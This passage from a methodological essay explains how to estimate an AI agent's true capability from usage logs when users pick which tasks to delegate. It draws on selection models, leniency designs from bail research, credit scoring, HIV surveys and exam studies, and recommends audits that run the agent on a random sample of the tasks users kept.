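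For the example log, the bivariate probit with r at 0.55 and its counterpart both predict 450 delegated tasks and 362 successes among them. On kept tasks, the probit predicts 45% success and its counterpart predicts 80.4%. No measure of fit can distinguish the two models, and neither can testing them on held-out delegated tasks, because they make the same prediction for every delegated task.

Software may still report that r differs significantly from zero, but Molenberghs and colleagues point out that such a test assumes the alternative model is right. In the example with bent quality scores, enough data would make the coefficient on λ highly significant even though nobody selected on hunches. A significant result shows only that r = 0 fits badly within one family of models, such as those with normal errors and straight-line effects, and the bad fit may come from that family's assumptions.

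An analyst may still have good reason to believe one model more than another, but that reason has to come from outside the log. For example, the analyst may think that developers' hunches predict success because their recorded forecasts did so in another project. Checking the fit is still worthwhile, because a model that fits the delegated tasks badly must have an error somewhere, but a good fit isn't evidence that the model is right about the kept tasks.

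### A lender that accepted nearly everyone

Lenders normally see repayments only from the applicants they accept. *Sample selection bias in credit scoring models* (Banasik, Crook and Thomas, 2003) used data from a lender that had temporarily accepted almost everyone and recorded which applicants it would normally have rejected. At the lender's usual threshold, a model trained only on the applicants it would normally have accepted was almost as accurate as one trained on all of them, so correcting for selection could improve accuracy only slightly.

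Banasik and Crook (2007) created a harder test in *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection* by simulating stricter acceptance thresholds. They built an acceptance rule from the records of 2,540 Scottish applicants and used it to rank 9,668 applicants from England and Wales. In the top fifth, 89% had repaid, compared with 67% overall. They trained models on two-thirds of the applicants in the top fifth, as if the lender had accepted nobody else, and tested the models on 3,222 applicants from the whole range.

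| Model | Applicants classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Probit trained on the top fifth | 70.1% |
| Bivariate probit with accepted applicants from the top fifth | 69.8% |
| Probit trained on the top fifth, with the cut-off set using the overall repayment rate | 72.8% |
| Probit trained on all applicants | 73.8% |

The bivariate probit achieved none of the possible 3.7-point gain. It also made almost no difference at the looser thresholds. Its estimates of r were between −0.10 and −0.01, and none differed significantly from zero.

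The test is weaker evidence against the bivariate probit than it seems. The acceptance rule used only recorded variables. Banasik and Crook withheld some of these from the repayment model, but the withheld variables evidently did little to predict repayment, and a bivariate probit has nothing to correct when the unrecorded reasons don't predict the outcome. Developers who read a ticket before deciding may well have information that isn't in the log, so r could be much larger in a usage log. The study also scored how well models classified individual applicants, which is a different task from estimating an average.

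The third row of the table may be the most useful for anyone with a usage log. Knowing the overall repayment rate, without knowing which rejected applicants would repay, recovered nearly three-quarters of the possible gain. The equivalent for an agent is its capability on the full list of tasks, which a firm can estimate from a random sample of them.

### HIV surveys in which people refused the test

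National surveys estimate how common HIV is by asking people for blood samples. People who suspect they have the virus may be more likely to refuse. In *Validation, Replication, and Sensitivity Testing of Heckman-Type Selection Models to Adjust Estimates*, Clark and Houle (2014) applied bivariate probits to five such surveys. They used one model for people the survey failed to contact and another for people who refused the test. The instruments included the interviewer's identity.

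For men in Zambia in 2007, the correction raised the estimate from 12.3% to 20.1%, close to the 21% that an earlier team had obtained from the same survey. For men in Zimbabwe, the estimate rose only from 14.8% to 15.1%. A second model setup gave similar results in most of the surveys. Although the paper's title includes the word "validation", these comparisons don't test the estimates against the true rates, because nobody knows how many of the men who refused had HIV. The two setups could agree because they share a mistaken assumption.

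Lesotho ran the survey twice, which provides the closest thing to a check. Coverage among men rose from 71% in 2004 to 88% in 2009, yet the measured HIV rate stayed at about 19%. If men with HIV had been much more likely to avoid the test in 2004, the rate should have risen as more men took part, unless HIV had become less common in the meantime. Consistent with this, the model's correction for 2004 was small, from 18.9% to 18.6%. The correction for 2009 was larger, from 18.5% to 20.2%, even though fewer men were missing, and Clark and Houle report that the software had trouble converging on an estimate for that year.

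Their confidence intervals are also too narrow. The interval for Zambian men, 18.9% to 21.2%, is about as wide as the uncorrected one because it leaves out the uncertainty about r. This omission is serious, since the correction of almost 8 points depends on r.

*Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design* shows how much the assumed distribution matters. It estimates HIV rates among women, using interviewers and gift vouchers as instruments. Among women who took the test, 27% had HIV. Filling in the missing results from recorded features gave 28%. Selection models that assumed normal errors gave 33% to 35%, and models that assumed a different relationship between the errors gave 37% to 39%. With the voucher as the only instrument, the interval for the normal model ran from 23% to 42%, which includes the uncorrected 27%.

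The choice of whom to include in the sample can also affect the estimated selection bias. *Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates* finds smaller corrections across seven African surveys than earlier work had. When the analysis included only people who had completed an interview, the estimated bias differed in size and direction from the estimate for all eligible household members.

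### Exams that let students choose questions

Exams offer a better test, because researchers can let students choose questions and then make them answer the rest. In *On the Viability of Some Untestable Assumptions in Equating Exams That Allow Examinee Choice*, Thissen, Wainer and Wang (1993) asked just over 200 high school chemistry students which of several multiple-choice questions they would rather answer, then had them answer all of them.

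*A new item response theory model to adjust data allowing examinee choice* (Pena, Costa and Oliveira, 2018) describes a pair of questions in which one was much harder than the other. The 20% of students who preferred the harder question did far better on the easy one they had turned down. The students who chose the easy question did better on both questions than those who chose the hard one. Because the stronger students were also better at choosing, outcomes on the unchosen questions were not missing at random, and a grader who saw only the chosen answers would have had to separate students' ability from their judgement in choosing. Thissen and colleagues concluded that a fair test with choice is "only possible when it is unnecessary".

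An agent log could confound skill and judgement in the same way. A user who writes good instructions may also be better at spotting suitable tasks, and the agent's success with that user would reflect both. People sometimes choose well, though. In *Effects of allowing examinees to select questions on a test of divergent thinking*, students taking a US graduate admissions test did significantly better on a question when they had chosen it than when they had to answer it.

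Bradlow and Thomas (1998) showed that when students choose which questions to answer, the standard exam model remains valid only if, roughly, their choices don't depend on their ability or on how they would have done on the other questions, given the answers on record. Pena and colleagues describe simulations with 5,000 students in which the standard model made questions look too easy when students could tell which ones they would get right, even for the 50 questions that everyone had to answer.

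The experiment with the chemistry students showed that choices carry information, but it didn't test a correction. *An empirical analysis of choice effects in examinee-selected items* (Liu and Wang, 2015) tested one. It gave 513 students, aged about 14, a mathematics test with two compulsory questions and seven pairs. The students chose one question from each pair, explained why, and answered both. Liu and Wang then left out the answers to the unchosen questions and fitted models in which a hidden trait behind students' choices could be correlated with their ability. The estimates from these models were closer to those from the full set of answers than the estimates from standard models were.

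This is the most encouraging result of the three fields, because the researchers had the missing answers and the correction moved the estimates towards them. But the test conditions favoured the models, since all the students faced the same nine items or pairs, answered two questions in common, and had just two options for each choice. Agent users bring different tasks and choose freely among them. Pena and colleagues note that one of Liu and Wang's models becomes impractical even for choosing 20 questions from 50, because there are about 47 trillion combinations. A firm could imitate the exam by having every user delegate the same few tasks, which would make it easier to separate differences between users from differences between the tasks they choose.

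### Signs that a selection model has failed

Passing these checks doesn't show that an estimate is right, but failing any of them is a good reason not to rely on it.

- The same variables appear in both equations. Without an instrument, the assumed curves determine r, as in the example with bent quality scores.
- The instrument barely changes how much users delegate, or leaves many tasks that users never delegate. Success rates for those tasks are then extrapolations.
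- The estimate of r is close to 1 or −1, or the software doesn't converge. When Banasik and Crook combined their bivariate probit with weighting, the estimate for the top fifth was −0.99. Accuracy fell to 56.8%, which is worse than predicting that everyone would repay.
- Reasonable changes to the model move the answer a lot. An analyst should at least try another error distribution, drop each instrument in turn and vary which tasks count as part of the list.
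- The estimate lies outside the worst-case bounds. Heckman's regression can produce such values if someone applies it to success and failure.
- The confidence interval is no wider than it was before the correction. It probably leaves out the uncertainty about r.
- The only evidence offered for the model is that it fits well or that r is statistically significant.
- The method doesn't allow for unrecorded reasons at all. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, for example, address selective labels in medical testing but assume that patients' recorded characteristics are enough to predict who is ill.

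## Use outside changes in how much users delegate

Even with a perfect instrument, a selection model has to assume how the agent would do on tasks that users never delegate. An analyst can also use the instrument more simply, to compare outcomes when users delegate more or less for reasons unrelated to the tasks. The extra successes when users delegate more show how well the agent does on tasks they would otherwise not have delegated.

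### Three teams with different habits

Suppose a firm sends incoming tickets to three teams in rotation, so each team gets a similar mix. The teams use the same agent and give it the same help, but one team delegates 20% of its tickets, another 40% and the third 60%. Assume for now that all three would rank the tickets in the same order, from most to least promising, and differ only in how far down the list they delegate. The table shows the results per 1,000 tickets.

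| Delegated | Completed | Success rate | Added compared with the row above | Completed among those added | Success on those added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 170 | 85% | | | |
| 400 | 316 | 79% | 200 | 146 | 73% |
| 600 | 438 | 73% | 200 | 122 | 61% |

The 60% team delegates the same 400 tickets that the 40% team would, plus 200 more. The agent's success rate on those 200 is

(438 − 316) / (600 − 400) = 61%.

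Economists call this kind of result local because it applies only to tasks that one team would delegate and another would keep. The result here is 12 points below the 73% in the 60% team's log.

If two teams delegate nearly the same share, the local figure approaches the marginal success rate, the rate on the next tasks users would delegate. In this example, average success is 91% − 0.3 × the share delegated. Multiplying that by the share gives the number of successes, which grows at a rate of

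marginal success rate = 91% − 0.6 × share delegated.

At 60% delegation, the marginal rate is 55%. It falls twice as fast as the average, so a firm that watches only the average may delegate too much. Under the simple delegation rule, delegating another ticket saves time only while the marginal rate is above 50%, if overhead is half the time a ticket takes by hand. On this line, the marginal rate reaches 50% when the team delegates about 68% of its tickets, while the average success rate is still above 70%.

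Estimating a marginal rate takes far more data than estimating an average. The 61% would have a margin of error of about 19 points with 500 tickets per team and about 6 points with 5,000. The margin also grows as the difference in delegation shrinks, because the analyst divides by that difference.

### The tickets no team delegates

The comparison doesn't measure how well the agent would do on the 400 tickets in every 1,000 that even the third team keeps. Extending a straight line through the three average success rates to full delegation gives a capability of 61%, which implies that the agent would complete 43% of these tickets.

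*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) extends worst-case bounds to several decision-makers. The analyst calculates bounds on capability from each team's results, then takes the highest lower bound, 43.8%, and the lowest upper bound, 83.8%. Both come from the team that delegates most, so the other two teams' results don't narrow the range, but they show a trend.

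If success keeps falling as teams delegate more, the agent would complete at most 61% of the remaining tickets, which lowers the upper limit to 68.2%. An analyst who also trusts the fitted marginal rate of 55% at the third team's cut-off can lower the upper limit to 65.8%. The lower limit stays at 43.8%, because success on the remaining tickets could fall suddenly to zero.

Chen and colleagues also describe conditions under which the added tasks alone are enough to measure capability. Under one such condition, the instrument raises the chance of delegation by the same number of percentage points for every task, whether or not it looks promising. In the example workplace, users normally delegate 80% of promising tasks and 10% of the rest. If the instrument raised these shares to 100% and 30%, it would add 100 tasks of each kind. The agent would complete 86 of the added promising tasks and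 36 of the others, or 61% of the 200, which equals its capability.

Few changes raise delegation equally for promising tasks and other tasks. The message in the previous section raised it by 10 percentage points for promising tasks and 30 for the others, so the agent completed only 48.5% of the added tasks. An analyst who treated that rate as the agent's capability would underestimate it by 12.5 points. A change that mainly reminded users of promising tasks would lead to an overestimate.

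### Find a change that affects only delegation

A valid instrument must be unrelated to how hard the tasks are, and it must affect recorded outcomes only through delegation. Chen and colleagues treat the second condition as automatic in their setting, where the decision-maker determines only whether anyone sees the outcome. With agents, this condition can easily fail, because the person who delegates a task may also write the instructions, choose the model and correct mistakes.

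Small violations can cause large errors. Suppose the 60% team writes better instructions, which raise its success rate from 68% to 73%. With ordinary instructions, it would have completed 408 tickets instead of 438, and the success rate on the added tickets would be 46% instead of 61%. The 5-point difference becomes a 15-point error because the better instructions help with all 600 delegated tickets, but the calculation divides the 30 extra successes by only the 200 added ones.

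A message that suggests the agent on randomly chosen tickets is one of the best outside changes to use, since chance alone determines which tickets get it. The message shouldn't include tips on using the agent, because better instructions would raise success directly. Some users may delegate just to comply, then give the agent less help than usual. If users have time to supervise only a few sessions a day, they may delegate tickets with the message in place of others they would have delegated. Showing the message to randomly chosen users on all their tickets avoids that substitution.

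Giving free credits to randomly chosen users makes delegation cheaper for them. But they may spend the credits on a stronger model, longer runs or repeated attempts, so the firm should hold the model and the number of attempts constant. It should also exclude from the analysis any tasks that users invent because they have credits.

Changing the default can increase delegation much more than a message can. But if the agent starts on every ticket unless the user stops it, it may have only the ticket's text to work from, and users may not notice when it needs help. The firm would then be measuring what the agent can do with less help from users. A milder option is to preselect the agent but still ask the user to write instructions and confirm.

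Firms often introduce tools to one team at a time, and a random order makes the teams comparable. If the waiting teams have no agent, they delegate no tasks, so the comparison gives only the success rate already in the log, for tasks that users chose to delegate. A staggered rollout is more useful when every team already has the agent and the rollout adds a feature that makes delegating easier, such as a button in the ticket tracker. Training courses are less suitable because they also change how people write instructions.

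A price change usually affects everyone at once, so the analyst has to compare the periods before and after it. The tasks may have changed between those periods, and a price cut may coincide with a new model. A higher price can also make users choose a cheaper model or stop runs early. Comparing users who pay the new price with similar users on fixed-price contracts helps account for other changes over time, but not for changes the price causes in how people use the agent.

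Outages also happen for reasons unrelated to a firm's tasks, but a complete outage has the same drawback as a rollout of access, because delegation falls to zero. Users may also do urgent tasks by hand and save the rest until the agent is available again, which changes the mix of tasks afterwards. If only one model is unavailable, users can switch to another. The developers Hua followed did this when they lost access to Claude Fable 5. That suspension would be a poor instrument because it changed the model they used without noticeably changing how much they delegated.

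Teams that delegate different amounts are easy to find, but they may also differ in their tickets and their skill with the agent. Sending tickets to teams in rotation removes the difference in tickets. To reduce the difference in skill, the firm could compare teams with similar experience and give them the same instructions template.

For most of these candidates, an analyst can check tasks that users almost always delegate, such as documentation updates. A message or a price cut can hardly change which of these tasks users delegate, so the agent's success rate on them should stay the same. If the rate changes, the instrument has probably affected something besides delegation. An unchanged rate is weaker evidence that the instrument affected only delegation, because users might change how they work only on less familiar tasks.

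### How judges' leniency reveals missing outcomes

Much of the work on comparing decision-makers concerns bail, where the outcomes of detained defendants are missing. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) proposed contraction, a method that uses differences between decision-makers to evaluate algorithms on such data.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied similar reasoning to release decisions for 758,027 defendants in New York City. Which judge heard a case depended mostly on who was working at the time, so judges in the same courthouse and period saw similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. The researchers started with the defendants released by the most lenient group, whose outcomes they knew, and removed those with the highest predicted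 risk until the release rate matched the next group's. Removing them would have reduced failures to appear in court by 20.1%, compared with the 9.9% reduction the stricter judges achieved.

A firm can do the same with the 60% team's log. Suppose a routing program picks the 400 tickets it rates most promising from the 600 the team delegated. If the agent completed more than 316 of those 400, the program chose better than the 40% team did. However, this method can't test a program that would delegate any tickets the team kept.

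Kleinberg and colleagues also found that judges were poor at ranking defendants by risk. The second-most-lenient group of judges could have drawn all its additional detentions from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but drew only a third of them from that group. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendation. If developers' hunches about agents are similarly noisy, the success rate on added tasks should be close to the average in the log. A large gap, as in the three-team example, would be evidence that users choose well.

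Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, estimated the average misconduct rate for all defendants, counting a missed court date or an arrest for a new crime as misconduct. If a "supremely lenient" judge released nearly everyone, the misconduct rate among that judge's released defendants would be close to the rate for all defendants. No such judge existed in their New York data, so they plotted each judge's misconduct rate among released defendants against the judge's release rate and extended the pattern to 100% release.

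| Method | Misconduct if all white defendants were released | Misconduct if all Black defendants were released |
|---|---|---|
| No extrapolation | 20.4–43.7% | 23.1–53.6% |
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% |
| Quadratic curve | 31.9% | 39.4% |
| Local line, giving most weight to lenient judges | 34.6% | 43.6% |

The three extrapolations differ by up to about 4 points, even though judges released 73% of defendants overall and several released a much larger share. Extrapolating from a team that delegates 60% of its tasks would be riskier.

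Arnold and colleagues tested their extrapolations on predicted misconduct, which they could calculate from recorded facts for all defendants, including those detained. They applied the same three methods to these predictions, and the results were close to the true average prediction for all defendants. This doesn't prove that the extrapolations were right for actual misconduct, but a failure would have been a reason to doubt them.

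In the example workplace, the same test correctly casts doubt on a straight-line estimate. The message raises delegation from 45% to 65% of tasks, and the success rate falls from 80.4% to 70.6%. A straight line through those points gives a capability of 53% at full delegation, 8 points below the true 61%. The share of routine tasks among those delegated falls from 75.6% to 67.7%, and extending that line gives 54% at full delegation, while the ticket tracker shows that the true share is 60%. The line for routine tasks is too steep, which is a reason to suspect that the line for success is too.

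Reporting a range would be safer. With the message, the agent completes 459 of 1,000 tasks and users keep 350 for themselves, so its capability is between 45.9% and 80.9%. If the agent does no better on those 350 than on the tasks users delegated because of the message, the upper limit falls to 62.9%. The resulting range includes the true 61% and is less than a third as wide as the worst-case range from the original log.

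### When teams disagree about which tasks are promising

Subtracting one team's results from another's gives the success rate on the added tasks only under monotonicity, which means that the team that delegates more would delegate every task the other team would. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025) explain in *Leniency Designs* that monotonicity is equivalent to all decision-makers ranking cases in the same order but using different cut-offs.

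Teams with different expertise can easily violate this. Suppose the agent completes 90% of database tickets and 70% of interface tickets. Out of every 100 tickets, one team delegates 30 database tickets and 10 interface tickets, and the agent completes 34. A second team delegates 10 database tickets and 50 interface tickets, and the agent completes 44. The second team delegates 20 more tickets and gets 10 more successes, which suggests a 50% success rate on the added tickets, lower than the agent's rate on either kind. The estimate is too low because the second team added 40 interface tickets and dropped 20 database tickets, and subtracting the first team's totals from the second's counts the successes lost on the dropped tickets against the added ones.

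Differences in skill cause the same problem even when teams want the same thing. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a study in which skill accounted for about 40% of the variation in how often radiologists made a diagnosis. They also cite research on panels of judges deciding the same case. Judges' rankings often differed, but not enough to bias the estimates substantially. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) describes a weaker form of monotonicity that allows skill to differ between groups of judges but not within them. For agents, this would mean comparing only teams with similar expertise.

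An analyst can look for violations in three ways:

- Count successes and failures per 1,000 tasks. With a shared ranking, a team that delegates more should have at least as many of each, apart from chance variation.
- Compare teams that delegate the same share. They should have the same success rate, because they should be delegating the same tasks.
- Compare delegation for each kind of task. A team that delegates more overall should delegate at least as much of every kind. Kleinberg and colleagues found this pattern for judges, with no predicted-risk group in which stricter judges released more defendants than lenient ones.

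The database example passes the first check but fails the third. If the log records the kind of ticket, comparing the teams separately for each kind gives the correct rates of 90% and 70%. If the teams differ in something the log doesn't record, all three checks may miss the problem. The first two can also fail because the teams get different tasks or help the agent to different degrees.

Extrapolation to full delegation can work even without monotonicity. Arnold and colleagues show that extrapolating along a straight line gives the right average in a simple model where judges differ in skill, provided skill is unrelated to leniency. For agents, though, skill may well be related to how much people delegate.

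Suppose the agent would complete 61% of all tickets, and each of three teams delegates the tickets it ranks as most likely to succeed. From the top of the ranking to the bottom, the agent's chance of success falls steadily by 60 points for the team most skilled at ranking, 40 for the middle team and 20 for the least skilled. If these teams delegate 20%, 40% and 60% of their tickets, respectively, the agent's success rates are 85%, 73% and 65%. A straight line fitted to these rates and extended to 100% delegation gives a capability of 44%. If the least skilled team delegates 20% and the most skilled 60% instead, their success rates are 69% and 73%, the middle team's stays at 73%, and the line gives 78%.

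A quadratic curve would give the correct 61% in both cases, because skill changes at a constant rate with the share delegated. But a one-point error in the middle team's success rate would move the estimate by 8 points. With 500 tickets per team, the margin of error would be roughly 13 points for the line and 60 for the curve. To rely on a curve, a firm would need many more teams, or some that delegate nearly everything.

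### Many users with few tasks each

Treating each user as a separate decision-maker brings back the selection the analyst was trying to remove if each user has only a few tasks. Delegation rates are then noisy, and someone with ordinary habits who happens to get several promising tasks will look like a heavy delegator. The approach is still tempting because firms may have hundreds of users but only a few teams.

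Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues give a rule of thumb that the bias remaining in a standard instrumental-variables regression is about the original bias divided by the F statistic, which measures how well users' identities predict delegation. For example, if the success rate is 80% in the log and 50% on added tasks, the original bias is 30 points. An F of 5 would leave a bias of about 6 points, for an estimate of about 56%.

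They recommend an estimator called UJIVE. For each ticket, it measures the user's delegation habits only from their decisions on other tickets, and compares them with those of colleagues who could have received the same ticket. This removes most of the bias from noisy delegation rates, but tickets still have to be assigned to users almost at random.

If the analyst replaces success in the same regression with a recorded feature, such as whether a task is routine, the result is the share of added tasks with that feature. In the example workplace, 50% of the tasks added by the message are routine, compared with 76% in the original log and 60% on the full list. A firm can use these shares to check how closely the added tasks behind its marginal success rate resemble the ones it wants to delegate next.

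## Run the agent on tasks users kept

A firm can estimate how well the agent would do on the tasks users kept by running it on a random sample of them. This requires no assumption about why users kept those tasks, and a few dozen runs can be enough to correct a badly misleading estimate from the log. Most of the difficulty is in running the agent fairly on work that nobody meant to give it.

### Set up the audit

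1. List the tasks before anyone decides who will do them. Becker and colleagues did this in METR's first productivity trial, but they asked developers to split anything longer than two hours, so their list could reveal little about long tasks. A firm that wants to know about long tasks should leave them whole.
2. Let users choose as usual, then draw from the tasks they kept. If users knew in advance which tasks would be drawn, they might choose differently. Somebody else should make the draw and keep a record of it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends documenting the random seed, who ran the draw and how the result was concealed.
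3. Ask the user to write instructions for each drawn task, as if delegating it, before starting work. Instructions written afterwards may give away the solution.
4. Run the agent in a copy of the working environment, with the model, tools and time limit that delegated tasks get. The user does the task by hand as usual, so a failed run delays nothing.
5. Mix the results with results from delegated tasks, and have people grade them all by criteria fixed beforehand, without knowing which tasks users had chosen to delegate.

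Running the agent within days of the draw is best, because old environments can be hard to rebuild. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Meta, where code search covers only recent versions of the code and some programming tools expire after 30 days. Running the agent early also keeps it from finding the user's finished solution.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small study that resembles an audit. METR rebuilt the environments for 18 issues from its first productivity trial and ran an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on them. The agent passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 points. METR reviewed 15 of the results by hand and found none ready to merge. It excluded several other runs because the agent had found the developer's own solution on GitHub. The model is long outdated, and the 18 issues weren't a random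 sample, since METR chose issues with tests and started with the shortest.

Grading must be equally strict for delegated and kept tasks. When METR (2026) asked maintainers to review agents' patches, it included 47 human-written patches that projects had already merged. The maintainers weren't told who had written each patch, and they accepted only 68% of the human-written ones. If an audit's graders passed 68% of good work and no bad work, they would pass only 31% of the kept tasks in the example workplace. Combining that with the log's more leniently judged outcomes would give a capability estimate of 53%, which is 8 points too low. Regrading some delegated tasks in the same batch would reveal the difference in strictness.

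### What 55 runs add

Suppose the firm in the example draws 55 of the 550 kept tasks and the agent completes 25 of them, or 45%. Users delegated 45% of all tasks and kept 55%, so

capability = 0.45 × 80.4% + 0.55 × 45% = about 61%.

Since the log already gives the outcomes of the delegated tasks, the only chance error comes from the kept ones. The 95% margin is

1.96 × 0.55 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 55 × 0.9) = about 7 points.

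The 0.9 is there because the audit has already covered a tenth of the kept tasks. To get the same precision without the log, the firm would have to run the agent on about 160 tasks drawn from all 1,000.

Stratified sampling, which means drawing separately from each kind of task, narrows the margin a little. If the firm draws 26 of the 260 kept routine tasks and 29 of the 290 kept hard ones, the sample can't contain too many routine tasks by chance. The margin falls to about 6 points, which would take 68 runs without stratifying. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) used stratified sampling to pick 50 of 200 benchmark tasks, matching the shares of eight categories. Stratifying by users' impressions as well would barely help here, but doubling the sample to 110 would bring the margin down to 4 points. A firm that mainly wants to know about long tasks should draw more of those, then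 weight the results to reflect their true share.

Auditing more tasks is usually better than repeating the same ones. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of sets of repeated runs were unanimous, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. If the correlation between two runs of the same task is 0.8, the firm learns about as much from running 11 tasks five times each as from running 13 tasks once. The margin would then be about 15 points.

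The table compares the audit with the main corrections already applied to this log. The true capability is 61%.

| Method | What it needs besides the log | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Observed success rate | Nothing | 80.4% |
| Weighting by label | Labels for kept tasks | 75.5% |
| Weighting by label and impression | Impressions recorded before each choice | 61%, margin 6 points |
| Worst-case bounds | Number of kept tasks | 36.2–91.2% |
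| Bounds if the agent does no better on kept tasks | Labels for kept tasks | 36.2–75.5% |
| Sensitivity analysis, factors 1 to 5 | Labels and evidence for the factor | 57.8–75.5% |
| Labels as a shadow variable | Labels for kept tasks | 38.9% |
| Tasks marked as reluctantly delegated | Users' marks | 56%, margin 7 points |
| Bivariate probit | A randomised message | 53% |
| Straight line to full delegation | A randomised message | 53% |
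| Audit of 55 kept tasks | 55 runs | 61%, margin 7 points |
| Stratified audit of 55 kept tasks | 55 runs and labels | 61%, margin 6 points |

Weighting by impression does as well as the audit only because the invented users chose what to delegate based on their impressions alone. In a real workplace, a firm could use an audit to find out whether users do this. The audit also measures the factor assumed in the sensitivity analysis. The odds of success are 4.1 on delegated tasks and 0.83 on audited ones, which gives a factor of about 5 for the whole list.

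### Tasks missing from the list

An audit can't cover tasks that nobody wrote down. If users also did 200 small jobs without opening a ticket, the agent's capability on all 1,200 tasks could be anywhere from 51% to 68%, even if the firm knew the result for every ticket. To find such jobs, the firm can message random employees at random times and ask what they are working on. This catches a five-hour job ten times as often as a half-hour one, so the firm should weight each job by the inverse of its length. People may still forget or leave out the smallest jobs.

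Other tasks are on the list only because the agent exists. If users invent 100 easy tasks and the agent completes 95 of them, capability on the longer list rises from 61% to 64%. When someone opens a ticket, the firm can ask whether they would do the task without an agent, then report the two groups of tasks separately. Answers will become less reliable as people forget how they used to work.

Participants may also withhold tasks, as they did in METR's second productivity trial (2026) to avoid working without AI. An audit removes that motive because it doesn't stop anyone from using the agent. But users may have other motives, such as confidentiality or fear of losing their jobs if the agent does well. Drawing tasks from the ticket tracker, instead of asking users to volunteer them, makes withholding harder.

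If a user refuses to release a drawn task, the firm should count its outcome as missing rather than draw a replacement, which would hide the uncertainty the refusal creates. Suppose users refuse 5 of the 55 tasks and the agent completes 23 of the other 50. Had it attempted all 55, it would have completed between 23 and 28, so the estimate of capability is between 59% and 64%, before allowing for chance.

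### Run the agent without its user

The agent may fail an audited task because it lacks something the user knows. Jha and colleagues found that developers' requests often relied on internal vocabulary and earlier changes without explaining them. Notes in which developers had set out their coding conventions and other internal knowledge raised an agent's success rate by 6.4 points when it had a basic set of tools, but gave no benefit when it had a fuller set. Having the user write the instructions supplies some of this context, but a user who never wanted to delegate the task may write them carelessly. Before the run, the firm could ask a colleague to check that the instructions would make sense to a new team member.

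The corrections a user makes along the way are harder to replace. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) collected 4,782 agent sessions from software engineers for *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, and a third of the sessions had at least three user messages. In a pilot on 700 benchmark tasks, they had agents work through each task over several turns, which roughly doubled the cost without a stable change in success. But the extra turns split up the request and added questions about the code, so the pilot doesn't show how much a user's corrections help.

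A simulated user could stand in for the real one, but it has to be based on a record of how the user behaves. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) built simulated users from recorded sessions by inferring what each person wanted and what had made them object. In 52% of replays, the simulated user asked for work the real user had never requested, and in 21% it left out a request that still applied. A task the user kept has no recorded session, so the simulation would have to rely on the user's behaviour in other tasks.

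A person can help the agent instead, within the limits set by the firm's definition of capability. If nobody is available, the firm should also rerun some delegated tasks without help. Suppose the agent completes 68% of those, compared with 80.4% with help, and 30% of the audited kept tasks. Combining the log's 80.4% with the unaided audit's 30% would give a capability estimate of 53%. But help nearly doubled the odds of success on delegated tasks, from 2.1 to 4.1. If it increased the odds on kept tasks by the same factor, the agent would complete 45% of them, and the estimate would return to 61%. The firm can check that assumption only by helping the agent with some kept tasks, so it should report the unaided result too.

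Some tasks, such as moving money or changing a live database, are too risky to run on the live system. The firm can often use a test version instead, or stop the agent before the irreversible step and have an expert judge what it was about to do. Either method may miss faults that appear only in the live system. The firm should treat tasks that remain too risky as missing data, like those users refuse to release.

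Someone should also read the transcripts, because a flaw in the audit may have caused a failed run. Kirgis and colleagues cite benchmarks in which tool-use errors accounted for half or more of the failures. The agent is responsible for some of those errors, but others come from missing tools or broken environments. The firm should decide beforehand which faults justify a second run and check successful runs for faults too, because rerunning only failures would give the agent extra chances and raise its success rate.

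### Replay delegated tasks or randomise the model

Replaying delegated tasks on another model takes less work than an audit, but it doesn't measure performance on the tasks users kept for themselves. Choosing which tasks to replay can also add more selection. Jha and colleagues built a benchmark from requests that Meta's developers had made to a coding assistant. They included only sessions with a single request, where tests could check the work and the resulting code had been merged. These filters reduced tens of thousands of code changes to 132 tasks, on which five models had success rates between 42.9% and 58.2%.

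The original sessions had all succeeded in the sense that their code was merged. The replays may have scored lower because developers finished some of the original code themselves, or because the tests required details that the request didn't mention, so the lower rates don't show that the newer runs were worse. Keeping only merged work can also favour the original assistant. Suppose two agents each complete 60 of 100 tasks, with 45 in common. If a firm replays only the 60 that the first agent completed, the first scores 100% and the second 75%.

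Longer sessions are harder to replay because the user's recorded messages may not suit what the new agent does. *SWE-Together* (2026) replays users' corrections from real sessions. Kim and colleagues found that in 96% of its replays, the simulated user at least once let the agent continue where the real user had stepped in. Their own simulator did this in 6%. Their simulator's ranking of five models was also closer than *SWE-Together*'s to a ranking based on real users' sessions, though five models is a small test.

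A firm can avoid simulation by choosing the model at random after the user has delegated a task. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) did this for each new conversation with a software agent, so every version got a similar mix of tasks. Changing the model affected users' ratings more than changing the software around it. This method compares models fairly on delegated work if users can't see which model was chosen before they delegate, and if the analysis includes the conversations they abandon. Outcomes for the tasks users kept are still missing, because those tasks are never assigned to a model.

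### Paired runs measure the selection gap

A selection gap is the difference in success between chosen and unchosen tasks under identical conditions. In the example workplace, it is 80.4 − 45.1, or about 35 points. In *Skill Following*, Cho and Park (2026) measured selection gaps for choices made by the agent. They gave 17 language models a searchable library of skills, which are short written guides to solving particular kinds of problem. Each model attempted every problem once without the library and once with it, deciding for itself when to search.

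For each model, they compared the unaided success rate on problems where it had found a skill with the rate on problems where it hadn't. Any difference existed before the skills could help or harm. In a log with only the skill-enabled runs, the difference in success between the two groups mixes three things:

difference in the log = selection gap + effect on chosen problems − effect on other problems.

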